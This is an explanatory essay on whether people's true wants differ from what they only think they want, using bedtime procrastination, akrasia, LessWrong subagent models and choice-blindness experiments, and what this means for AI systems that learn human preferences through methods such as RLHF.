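# Is there a real difference between what people truly want and what they only think they want, and what does it mean for AI that learns human values?

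## What does it mean to only think you want something?

A person's *true want* is what she really wants, whatever she says, believes or does now. Her *mistaken wants* are the things she pursues or says she wants but, according to somebody, does not truly want. People draw this distinction every day. Smokers tell their doctors that they don't really want to smoke, and parents tell overtired children that they really want to go home to bed. It is much less clear whether the distinction corresponds to any fact about the smoker or the child. Philosophers since Plato have argued over a related question, how people can act against their own judgement. More recently, the distinction has become a practical problem for engineers who build AI systems that work out what people want and then act on it.

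A woman says at noon that she wants to be asleep by eleven. At eleven she is on the sofa scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't stop until one. In the morning she regrets it.

Sleep researchers call this bedtime procrastination, a term Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Bedtime procrastination* for failing to go to bed at the intended time when no external circumstance prevents it. *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026) discusses a diary study in which residential college students went to bed later than they had intended on 54% of nights. They lost up to an hour of sleep as a result, because they still got up at about the same time. *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* points out that people rate sleeping above average for enjoyment, so dislike of sleep does not seem to be the cause.

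### Three readings of one night

On one reading, the woman truly wants sleep and the scrolling is a lapse, because she chose her bedtime with a clear head and regretted missing it the next morning. In the philosopher Alfred Mele's explanation of such lapses, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), the strength of a desire may not match how highly a person values its object, and people often desire immediate rewards more strongly than they think those rewards deserve. Kroese and colleagues also treat the behaviour as a failure of self-regulation. In their survey of 177 adults, people with better self-regulation reported less bedtime procrastination (a correlation of −0.52). This is weaker support than it looks, because both scores were self-reported and the questionnaire measured delay against the person's own earlier intention, so it already treated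 the noon statement as the standard. The later study *Sleepless in Germany* links the habit to lower life satisfaction, but the habit accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in life satisfaction.

Alternatively, scrolling may be what she truly wants, and her statement at noon may express only what she thinks she wants, or what she would like other people to see her wanting. After all, she could have gone to bed at eleven, and she stayed up with the phone. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held a strong version of this idea about judgements of what one ought to do. For Hare, sincerely accepting "I ought to sleep now" involves going to sleep if one can. If she doesn't, either she is literally unable to stop scrolling or her "ought" is in inverted commas, meaning that she is reporting what most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say she should do. Many philosophers find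 this too simple. Michael Bratman's counterexample is a man called Sam, well into a bottle of wine the night before an early start, who tells a friend, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam doesn't seem to be reporting anyone else's opinion.

On the remaining reading, the *peer view*, both wants are hers and neither is more real than the other. They compete for control of what she says and does, and the want for sleep won at noon while the want to scroll won at eleven. Some people who think this way speak of *subagents*, parts of a mind that they describe as if each had its own goals. This is a way of modelling a person, and it doesn't have to mean that she has a separate organ for each goal. Modelling her this way can change the remedy. In the Alignment Forum's entry on subagents, Bloom, Sotala and Nesov contrast people who prescribe more willpower with people who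 would rather settle the disagreement between the parts.

Spending two hours on the phone may also be a choice on some nights and not on others. In the student study, the most common reason for staying up was losing track of time (32.6%), followed by wanting some "me" time (20%). We can learn what a woman prefers if she stayed up on purpose to get back a little freedom after a long day, but not if she lost track of time, because then she made no decision. For this reason, Suh argues against treating every late night as a failure of self-control.

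### Wants, preferences and akrasia

Philosophers usually call wanting "desire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with its ordinary signs. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and believes it would be good. These signs normally occur together, so we can tell who wants tea without a theory of desire. They can conflict when someone is choosing between scrolling and sleeping at eleven o'clock. According to the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. By that measure, she plainly wants to scroll, and wants it more than sleep. If wanting something means believing it is good, she may want sleep more. If it depends on what would please her, the answer rests on facts she may not know herself. Part of the disagreement about what she truly wants is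 therefore about which sign of wanting should count.

The strength of an impulse also doesn't determine how much she wants something. A very sleepy parent may be slower to act for her child's welfare but care about it just as much. Wants can also persist while having no effect at all, and philosophers call these *standing* desires. The woman may still have wanted sleep at eleven, when she was absorbed in her phone, and she may have wanted to scroll at noon even though the phone was in her bag.

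A *final* want is wanting something for its own sake, and an *instrumental* want is wanting it as a means to something else. A commenter on the forum post *Don't use the phrase "human values"* gives the example of wanting to go to the store only because you think it has the food you're after, which is an instrumental want. A single want can be both, as when someone wants to sleep because they like sleeping and because they want a clear head for work.

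Her *stated preference*, what she says she prefers, is to sleep. Her *revealed preference*, what her choices show when taken at face value, is on this night to scroll. Revealed preference appeals to economists because it promises to derive what a person prefers directly from what she chooses, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains. Taking a choice at face value means assuming that she knew her options and chose among them without error, and someone who sees her scrolling as a lapse would deny that assumption.

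*Akrasia* is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. In an influential 1970 paper, Donald Davidson set three conditions for it: the person acts intentionally, believes an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The woman clearly meets the last condition at noon, but she has to meet it at eleven. If she decided at a quarter to eleven that one late night wouldn't matter, she changed her mind and was not akratic. Richard Holton would still call her weak-willed if she had made a resolution specifically to resist the phone and then unreasonably dropped it. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (Sebo, 2014) lists other ways to explain away apparent akrasia. Perhaps she went against what other people think best, or behaved compulsively. Sebo objects that these explanations fail in at least some cases, where people do seem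 to act against what they themselves think best at that moment.

### Four ways of not truly wanting it

"She doesn't truly want it" can mean several things. The least controversial is that her want rests on a false belief about how to get something else she wants. Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he believes is gin, and drink it. His want to drink it is real enough to explain what he does next, but Williams concluded that it gives him no reason to drink, because it depends on a false belief. If someone tells him the liquid is petrol, he will no longer want to drink it, but he will still want gin. Nearly everyone accepts this as a mistake, since only his belief is wrong and he would agree once he smelled the glass.

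People can still disagree about how to use the word "want". The blog post *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) describes someone tempted by a plastic apple that he takes for a real one. Intuitively, he desires to eat it, but he doesn't if a theory of desire is meant to pick out the wants whose fulfilment is good for a person. The woman's night of scrolling would be the same kind of case as the petrol if she scrolled only because she believed that the screen made her drowsy, when it actually kept her awake.

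A wrong forecast of how something will feel is also a false belief, but it undermines a want only if the feeling was what the person was after. Suppose she expects an hour of videos to relax her and it leaves her restless. If she scrolls to keep up with her friends, a dull hour disappoints her but doesn't show that she didn't want it. The noon forecast could instead be the wrong one, if she pictured herself falling asleep at eleven but would have lain awake until midnight. Williams allowed for a similar case, in which a person wants some change because he has not imagined concretely enough what it would be like, and may lose the desire once he does. It is also unclear which of her verdicts to accept, since she may be enjoying the videos at midnight but feel only tired at seven. How often people get such forecasts wrong is a question for experiments.

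The idea that she could be wrong about what she wants now is even more contested. At noon she says, and believes, that she wants to be asleep by eleven, but perhaps she has only absorbed some health advice and has no such desire. This differs from saying it to look sensible in front of a colleague, when she would know she was pretending. Williams accepted that people can be ignorant of some of their own motives. When a man who needs medicine persistently denies any interest in his health, we may go on thinking that "really at some level he must want to be well". We may be right, or we may simply be unable to imagine not caring. To show that he is wrong about himself, we need some fact about what he wants that does not depend on what he believes he wants, and the rival theories of desire disagree about where to look for it.

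The woman may also have made no factual mistake for anyone to correct. She knows that the videos keep her up and how she will feel at seven, and she knows that she wants both the videos and the sleep. Jonathan Adler points out that when two beliefs cannot both be true, the conflict must weaken at least one of them, but two desires that cannot both be satisfied can each stay as strong as before. Evidence that a meeting is on Tuesday counts against its being on Wednesday, but wanting to sleep is no evidence against wanting to scroll. Williams likewise distinguished desires that rest on false belief from merely imprudent or regrettable ones, which he thought raised different issues. Anyone who still calls one of the woman's desires the true one needs some other ground, such as *endorsement* (she approves of the desire on reflection and takes it as her own) or *idealisation* (she would have it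 if she had better information and reasoned better). Philosophers dispute both. People can agree about the petrol whichever of the three readings of her night they hold, but they disagree about conflicts like this one.

### What should an assistant do at eleven o'clock?

*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, speech or ratings, and act on it. Designers use it because nobody can write down in advance everything a user cares about. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system observes someone's behaviour and estimates a reward function, a numerical score for what she wants, that would explain what she does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, people compare possible outputs and the system fits a reward function to their comparisons. Recommender systems use engagement, and as Zhi-Xuan and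 colleagues note, many papers in that field assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. According to the forum post on "human values", the phrase is ambiguous because it can refer to people's current preferences, the preferences they would have after reflection, or what is morally good.

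Suppose the woman's phone has an assistant whose job is to serve her, and it is eleven at night. A designer who regards the scrolling as a lapse will have the assistant act on what she said at noon by dimming the screen, stopping the feed, and perhaps even locking the app until morning. If she gets around the lock and regrets it at breakfast, the designer will take her regret as confirmation. A designer who thinks she truly wants to scroll will have the assistant line up the next video and treat her noon remark as something people say but don't really mean, and will find support for this in the record of her nights. Both designers can have the same data, and more of it may only make each of them more certain. On the peer view, there is no real want for the assistant to find, so it needs some way of giving weight to both wants. It could allow half an hour of videos and then fade the screen,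 but someone would have to justify the half hour.

What the assistant could usefully tell her also depends on what has gone wrong, if anything has. If she thinks the screen makes her drowsy, it can give her the facts and leave the decision to her. If she keeps expecting the videos to relax her, it can show her what she wrote on the last ten mornings. It would have weaker evidence for telling her that she doesn't want the sleep she says she wants, since it would be relying on her behaviour, which she could explain in other ways. If she knows all of this and wants both the sleep and the videos, no information it could offer would help, and it would still have to decide whether to load the next video.

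## Why might there be no true want behind the competing ones?

The designers who gave the phone's assistant opposite instructions both assumed that the woman has a true want for it to find. People who hold the peer view reject that assumption, and their argument goes like this:

1. Several processes produce what a person says and does, and each of them pursues something.
2. Each process sometimes wins control.
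3. To call one of them "the person", and its goal her true want, we need a criterion.
4. Every criterion that anyone has offered either repeats the verdict of one of the competitors or assumes the answer.
5. So no fact picks out the true want, and an AI with instructions to serve true wants takes a side, even if its designers think it is making a discovery.

The first two steps are claims about how minds work. They match Kaj Sotala's model in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, which describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and "no straightforward hierarchy". Whether the brain contains such subagents is a question for neuroscience, but the description fits the woman's night well enough. The third step is hard to deny, because anyone who says she truly wants sleep must mean more than that sleep is one of the things she wants. The argument therefore depends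 mostly on the fourth step.

Judging by what she wants at noon, when she is calm, is bound to favour sleep, because the videos don't tempt her then and she has nothing to give up yet. Judging by her regret at seven has the same bias, because by then she has had the videos and only the tiredness is left. Judging by what she does on most nights favours the videos, and it assumes that actions are better evidence than words, which is what the designers disagree about.

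Consistency over time doesn't tell us which preference to give up, though it looks like a more neutral test. In *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, the writer would rather be wide awake on a morning a month from now than spend the night before it reading comments online, but expects to prefer the comments when that evening comes. The writer calls this pattern, known as hyperbolic discounting, irrational because how much a day's delay matters depends on how far off the day is. That may be right, but the woman would be just as consistent if she planned at noon to stay up until one and then did so.

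The fourth step is open to the objection that a verdict from an interested party can still be correct. If two brothers dispute an inheritance and one says that their father left him the house, his interest is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make him wrong. Someone who holds the peer view will answer that the brothers can check the will, whereas in the woman's case there is nothing comparable to check. The dispute is mainly about whether that is true, and a list of failed criteria can't prove it. The argument so far also leaves out endorsement and idealisation, which philosophers have developed much further than the rough tests above.

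### How much does the argument rule out?

People sometimes take the argument in a *strong form*, in which there is no distinction between true and mistaken wants. The man about to drink petrol wants both the petrol and gin, and neither want is mistaken. In the *weak form*, people can be mistaken about means, and only conflicts between final wants have no correct answer. The man is then mistaken about the petrol, but the woman isn't mistaken if she wants both the sleep and the videos for their own sake.

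The weak form is much easier to believe, and if it is true, an assistant can still correct her false beliefs about the screen without taking anyone's side.

Distinguishing a mistake about means from a conflict of final wants depends on being able to tell a person's beliefs from her wants. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), one commenter mentioned the man who created Time Cube, a website devoted to a delusional theory of time. The commenter thought the man's false beliefs were so bound up with his identity that not much of him would remain without them. Another participant replied that everyone has some separation between beliefs and desires, and that in some people it is clear enough to leave a fairly definite way of helping them. If that is right, the distinction between mistaken means and conflicting final wants will be clear for some people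 and blurred for others.

Neither form of the argument denies that people want things, but Mitchell Porter went further in the same discussion. He pointed out that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, so whenever we ascribe a preference to a physical system, we are interpreting it. Others replied that some systems leave little room for interpretation, such as a thermostat, whose physics closely matches the goal of reaching a set temperature. Anyone who agrees with Porter can't use the argument for the peer view, because that argument starts by ascribing goals to the processes inside a person.

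### Whose preferences should an AI extract?

The dispute developed between 2009 and 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Many members expected someone to eventually build an AI powerful enough to carry out human preferences on a very large scale, and some hoped to "extract" those preferences from people in a tidy, rational form. Dai designed an imaginary agent to test such plans.

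The agent in Dai's model has two parts. The unconscious part, which he calls the master, wants health, sex, status and power. It can't move the body, but it influences the conscious part, the slave, through pleasure and pain, and it can also rewrite the conscious part's final wants. The conscious part does all the talking and acting. It wants to feel pleasure, to avoid pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has made it want, but it doesn't know that the unconscious part exists. In Dai's example, the agent thinks it loves number theory for its own sake, but it does so because mathematics is a route to status. One day it decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and takes up politics and philanthropy, unaware that its circumstances have changed and that another career now promises more status.

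The model accounts for some familiar human behaviour. The agent can honestly say that it wants power only in order to help people, and then lose interest in helping them once its power is secure. It likes pleasure, but it doesn't want anyone to wire a source of constant pleasure into its brain, and it can't quite explain why. (Such an agent would gain little status or power, so the unconscious part has given it an aversion to the idea.)

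One way to decide whose preferences an AI should extract is to treat the agent as a single individual. The unconscious part's goals then look like the true ones, and the love of number theory looks like a means to them. Similarly, a chess program may contain a routine whose only task is to protect the queen, but we wouldn't call that the program's real goal. Dai objected that the conscious part in his model, unlike the routine, is conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings count morally. The conscious part also runs the agent from day to day and could rebel. For example, it could write an altruistic AI and switch it on before the unconscious part had time to delete the conscious part's altruism.

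A second answer is to extract only what the conscious part wants. But its wants keep changing, so the result would depend on when the AI happened to look, and this arbitrariness seemed wrong to Dai. The remaining answer is a compromise between the two parts. Dai associated it with the economist Robin Hanson and admitted that he didn't understand the reasons for it. Any compromise would also need a method, and Sotala notes that many ways of combining the preferences of several agents fail to produce a consistent ordering.

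The first two answers illustrate the fourth step of the argument. If we ask which part set the goals, we get the unconscious one, and if we ask which part is aware of having them, we get the conscious one. Both questions are reasonable, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

Chance may be less of a problem than Dai thought. One commenter pointed out that people fall in love partly by accident and don't love their partners any less when they reflect on this. Change over time is harder to dismiss, because a person's younger and older selves can each reject what the other wants. Another commenter imagined extracting the conscious wants of a boy who cares about sweets and video games and finds girls disgusting. An AI that protected those wants would keep him that way forever. Someone else replied that he was glad to have outgrown such tastes, but that for the boy he had been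 fifteen years earlier the change was a disaster, "tantamount to death".

One commenter tried to avoid the problem by arguing that we are the conscious part and we are designing the AI, so whatever we decide to build will express our preferences, including any concern we have for the unconscious part. Another was happy to give the unconscious part's goals exactly as much weight as the conscious part wanted.

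This reply is a good answer to the practical question of who will decide, and people who build an AI can hardly decide from any point of view but their own. But it doesn't show that the conscious part's wants are the true ones. A person who drafts the contract for a house she owns jointly with her brother will probably look after her own interests, but the house is still half his. The reply also assumes that the conscious part does the designing, which the next version of the model put in doubt.

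Dai had left akrasia out. Scott Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010) tries to include it, mainly by letting the unconscious part control action. The conscious part controls only speech and works like a public relations agency. People want sex, status and survival, but they win friends by caring about love, compassion and honour, and most are bad liars. It therefore helps if the conscious part sincerely believes that its goals are admirable.

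Someone whose actions never matched these professed goals would soon lose all his friends, and his conscious part would also begin to notice. So in Alexander's account, the unconscious part allows some good behaviour. A man in love with an environmentalist might give the World Wildlife Fund a few dollars, though perhaps not a thousand. He might also give a little when nobody is watching, to keep believing that he cares about rainforests. Akrasia happens when the admirable goal demands more sacrifice than this belief is worth to him. Alexander's own example was crossing the street to avoid a beggar. This makes sense if he wanted to keep both his money and his idea of himself as compassionate, since he never had to refuse. It makes little sense if he simply wanted the beggar to have the money, or simply didn't.

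On this account, the woman is sincere at noon when she says she wants to be asleep by eleven, and her sincerity is part of what makes the statement useful to her. The model doesn't show that the videos are what she really wants. In it, admirable goals do change what people do, as long as they don't have to give up too much, and a goal can have a self-serving origin and still be a goal. The economist Bryan Caplan is more dismissive. According to a passage that Alexander's earlier post *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* quotes in order to dispute it, he believes that much talk of self-control problems comes from a wish to look good, with no genuine inner conflict behind it. To dismiss the want for sleep as just a wish to look good, we would again need a criterion, such as the rule that whatever controls action is the person. In Dai's version of the model, that rule would have favoured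 the conscious part.

The evidence for the model was thin. Alexander relied on his own behaviour, some psychological findings about people who invent reasons for their actions, and a charity's complaint that many people offered help but few followed through. Some readers had simpler explanations. People may cross the street because they dislike awkward encounters, which is a rational reason to do so. One commenter had never felt divided. She said her occasional akrasia only showed that she was "conflicted", and that one mind can have conflicts without containing two. A commenter on Dai's post similarly complained that the model replaced one little person in the head with two and explained nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, thought that the only master with a coherent purpose was natural selection, which has no moral authority and isn't present to give orders.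 He regarded its leftover influences as part of the conscious person rather than as somebody else.

These objections count against the picture of two agents, each with its own plans. They weaken the peer view less, because it requires only that wants conflict and that no fact ranks one above another. A woman who is a single agent can still want both the sleep and the videos.

### Could we keep only the part that plans?

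Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, hoped that neuroscience might show how to rank the competing wants. His *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) starts from a theory that three systems in the brain contribute to every choice. *Model-based control* chooses by predicting outcomes. *Model-free control* chooses by stored values of past actions, so it repeats what worked before. A Pavlovian system approaches pleasant things and withdraws from unpleasant ones. The three often favour different choices, which could explain why human choices are inconsistent. He suggested that the model-based system on its own might have something close to a utility function, a consistent numerical scale of how good each outcome is, and that the other two systems might only obscure it.

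If so, an AI could work from the planning system's values and ignore the rest. Muehlhauser suggested that on reflection he might accept an extrapolation of those values as his own, and reject the other outputs as the work of "dumb systems" that evolved because they needed few resources to run. He had first written "would" and changed it to "might", and he said nobody yet knew whether the planning system has a coherent utility function.

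Part of the proposal is sound even on the weak form of the peer view. A habit can persist after it stops serving its purpose. For example, an animal may keep pressing a lever for cheese after the experimenter has poisoned the cheese. If the woman opens the app out of habit on a night when nothing in it interests her, she gets nothing she wants, and we can call that an error without ranking her final wants.

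The rest of what the proposal would discard may matter more. Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it would so conveniently make the problem far easier. He predicted that someone would then jump up and announce that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Some commenters suspected that their consciences were there too. One often caught himself in coldly antisocial reasoning and worried that whatever had kept him from acting on it belonged to the systems marked for removal. Another felt that arithmetic alone would lead him to kill a million people to save a million and ten without hesitation, and that his objection came from something more like aversion. He called this weak evidence, and he was right, because introspection is a poor guide to which brain system does what.

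A different commenter gave a reason to distrust any one system by itself. Natural selection has only acted on what the systems do together. Suppose the planning system gives an outcome a value of 5 when everyone would agree it is worth more than 20. This would never have caused trouble if another system had always supplied the missing 15. An AI that read only the planning system would treat 5 as the full value and might sacrifice the outcome for something trivial. Someone replied that a planning system that knows enough about the brain should be able to predict what the others will contribute. Another person doubted that the systems' values add up, since perhaps only one system is active at a time. Adding them is therefore speculative, but even if they don't add up, selection would have had just as little chance to correct a planner that always worked alongside the others.

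It is also unclear where the planning system gets its final goals. According to a much later comment on Muehlhauser's post, the basic signals of good and bad come from something like the Pavlovian system, and the planner only learns to predict them. If so, the proposal would keep the woman's ability to work out how to be asleep by eleven but discard her reasons for liking sleep.

The fourth step of the argument also applies to Muehlhauser's criterion. He proposed to keep whatever he would accept on reflection. But reflecting on one's values mostly means imagining and comparing outcomes, which is what the planning system does, so reflection was unlikely to favour habit.

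### Is it an error to want to punish?

The attempts so far tried to rank the parts of a person. Phil Goetz, another LessWrong contributor, asked whether we can even say which of a person's responses are wants and which are faults in her reasoning. His *Human errors, human values* (2011) recalls an earlier discussion in which he argued that people want criminals to suffer even when there is a painless and cheaper way to prevent crime. Most readers called this an error of judgement. They reasoned that the urge to punish evolved because it reduced crime, and that we should drop it now that we can reduce crime more effectively by other means.

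Goetz then applied the same reasoning to sex. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, and people could reproduce far more efficiently than by "going out to bars every evening for ten years". Yet hardly anyone concludes that the desire is an error we should get rid of. Goetz concluded that there is no point in trying to design an AI that encodes human values until somebody has a general procedure for telling values from errors. The formal version of this problem arises whenever a system tries to infer what people want from what they do, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and errors.

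His readers had confused two kinds of purpose. Natural selection favoured punishment because of its effects, but it doesn't follow that a person who wants to punish is after those effects. If he is, he resembles the man with the petrol, and he will lose interest in punishment once he learns of a better way to prevent crime. If he still wants the criminal to suffer after that, he wants it for its own sake. Likewise, couples who use contraception haven't misunderstood anything about sex. So the reasoning about evolved purposes doesn't show that either desire is an error. On the weak form of the peer view, there is nothing more to settle, and people who find the desire to punish repugnant have a moral objection to it but haven't found a mistake.

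Philosophers have a more careful version of the readers' argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate it with a pill that makes you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Once you learn about the pill, you no longer have any reason to hold the belief, though it may still be true. The argument is that we should treat a value the same way if evolution gave it to us by a process that doesn't track the truth. Some philosophers have used this argument against retribution in particular.

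This might justify treating punishment and sex differently. People who want to see a criminal suffer usually believe that he deserves it, and evolution could have given them that belief whether or not it is true. Sexual desire doesn't rest on any comparable belief. But the argument works only if there is a truth about what criminals deserve that doesn't depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad observe that nobody tries to debunk the rules of etiquette by explaining where they came from, because we think our attitudes settle what the rules are. Some philosophers also object that arguments of this kind would undermine far too many of our other beliefs.

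The first comment on Goetz's post proposed the sort of procedure he had asked for, which was to check our responses for consistency. If two situations are alike in every way that matters and we respond to them differently, at least one response is an error. Suppose people would treat a runaway trolley differently from a runaway subway car, with the same number of lives at stake. Nobody could defend the difference, so we would have found a mistake without asking which part of the mind it came from.

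This is the most promising of the early replies, because it relies only on the person's own judgements. It works less well when people disagree about which cases are alike. Many people would pull a switch to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a large man into its path to save the five. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on welfare, regard the cases as alike and the reluctance to push as an error. But some commenters who would push the man hesitated over a surgeon who kills one healthy visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients. They pointed out that people would stop going to hospitals if surgeons did this, so perhaps that case is different. The commenter who proposed the test accepted that we have to choose which similarities take priority over which intuitions.

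Even when two cases are plainly alike, consistency requires only that a person judge them the same way, and doesn't determine which judgment should change. The woman may think it is fine for her to stay up until one before an early start, but silly for her sister to do so. She could make these judgments agree by deciding that she should go to bed, or that it is fine for her sister to stay up too.

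Goetz thought that a working procedure would first require everyone to accept utilitarianism and agree on how to add up welfare. For someone who holds the peer view, that would be taking a side on a very large scale. But he also saw a problem with giving up the distinction altogether. If we can't divide a human being into values and the methods that serve them, he wrote in the same discussion, then any "improvement" in human reasoning only produces different answers, which are wrong by human standards. Nobody could then talk of improving people, and a site like LessWrong could not help its readers avoid systematic errors, which is its purpose, because there would be no such errors.

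That is a serious objection to the strong form. A commenter replied that we can show people that they have misread an unreliable medical test, or judged two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and they can understand the mistake and avoid it next time. Goetz agreed that some problems have answers we can know. These examples are errors of belief, which the weak form can account for. The commenter added that when someone's values contradict each other, it is much harder to know where to look for evidence, because our only source is what people generally do and say, and the contradiction came from that same source.

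## Can people be wrong about what they want?

It is harder to show that someone is wrong about what she wants than that she has misread a medical test, because it is less clear what to compare her answer with. Psychologists have approached this with experiments in which they know something about a person's choice that she doesn't, such as what influenced it or which option she picked a moment ago. People make a surprising number of mistakes in these experiments, and the mistakes are the best evidence that someone can merely think she wants something. But a person can be wrong about why she wants something, or how much she will enjoy it, and still be right that she wants it.

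### Do shoppers know why they prefer something?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which they pretended to run a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns also showed a bias towards the right. It is unclear how general the effect is, and Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, mention that people may favour the middle of a row instead.

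Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using general ideas about what influences people, not by observing their own minds. Another of their experiments supports this more directly. Students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but readers of both versions found the passage about equally moving, with no measurable difference. Yet 86% of the students who read the description said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so the first group's explanations were no better than an outsider's guess.

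Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. They also admitted picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too.

Even if we accept the result, it shows only that people can be ignorant of the causes of their preferences. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar criticism of those who use the stockings to argue that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy. The shoppers were wrong about a psychological cause of their decision, which is different from being wrong about the decision itself. A shopper who points to the right-hand pair knows which pair she has picked. If she buys it because she thinks it is better made, she has a false belief about the stockings, like the man who thinks the petrol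 is gin, but she still wants good stockings. Similarly, the woman on the sofa may not realise that she is scrolling because of an argument at work, but she may still want to scroll.

People also know more about their choices than the stocking experiment suggests. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* describes experiments in which participants chose between options with several attributes. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight each person gave each attribute. The results matched people's own reports fairly well, with average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 depending on the study. Between a third and a half of the participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A sample of decision scientists had predicted much less self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson's theory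 allows for results like these, since they expected people to be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and plausible. For example, a shopper would think of price as a reason for her choice, but not the position of the stockings.

### Would you notice if someone swapped your choice?

*Choice blindness* is failing to notice that someone has replaced the option you chose with one you rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even including swaps they reported noticing afterwards,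 they detected no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made, with as much detail, feeling and confidence as when there had been no swap. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the new face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. The same research group later got similar results with tastes and smells. People noticed no more than half of the swaps even when the two tastes were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

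This looks like much better evidence for the distinction between true and mistaken wants, because the participant seems to be wrong about what she prefers and not just about why she prefers it. But she might have noticed the swap and said nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) gives good reasons to doubt him. The researchers replaced the card trick with a computer and measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer made eight swaps for each person. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When they later saw a sheet of all the pairs and were asked which ones the computer had swapped, they identified 83% of the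 swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had widened on those trials too. Some had thought they must have pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and then gave reasons for liking the pictures anyway.

In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces, and they could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Grassi and colleagues combined the two experiments and estimated that people had noticed about 65% of the swaps they didn't report. This estimate depends heavily on the mix of pictures. It may be too high, because people can remember their choice when they see the sheet without having noticed the swap at the time. It may also be too low, because people are bad at remembering strangers' faces. The pupil measurements don't depend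 on memory, but another team that found the same widening interpreted it as mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap.

The share of swaps that people notice also varies widely between studies and depends on when researchers ask. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested the kind of decision an eyewitness makes, and participants reported 19% of the swaps immediately but 61% at some point. Among the adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, detection rose from about 10% at the time to about 56% afterwards. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people judging faces noticed 34% of the swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of those between sad ones, including the swaps they mentioned later. The later figures aren't entirely reliable either, because people who have just learned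 about a trick may claim to have seen through it. Still, researchers can no longer safely assume that people who don't mention a swap failed to notice it.

Some people probably do miss the swap, and they are certainly wrong about which option they chose, but this is a mistake about the past. A participant is wrong about what she wants now only if she still prefers the first face while sincerely saying that she prefers the second. Her preference may have changed instead. In a computerised replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time, and their preferences shifted towards the faces they believed they had chosen. The shift lasted for minutes but had disappeared when the researchers tested them again days or weeks later. A participant who praised the second face may therefore have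 been truthfully reporting her preference at that moment, even though the trick had caused it.

Others seem to keep their original preference. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* examined what people said when they failed to notice that their chosen financial option had been swapped for another. In 62% of cases their responses still fitted their original preference, and only 20% implied a significant change. Someone whose preference survives a swap has a fairly stable want, and it would be a mistake to give her the swapped option. But if she is still describing what she originally wanted, she is mistaken only about which option she was given. Neither group provides a clear case of someone who sincerely reports a want that she doesn't have.

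Choice blindness could matter for AI because developers train chatbots on people's comparisons of possible answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two chatbot answers. After four of each worker's choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked for their reasons. Workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate". Wu concludes that the way developers ask for people's preferences helps create those preferences.

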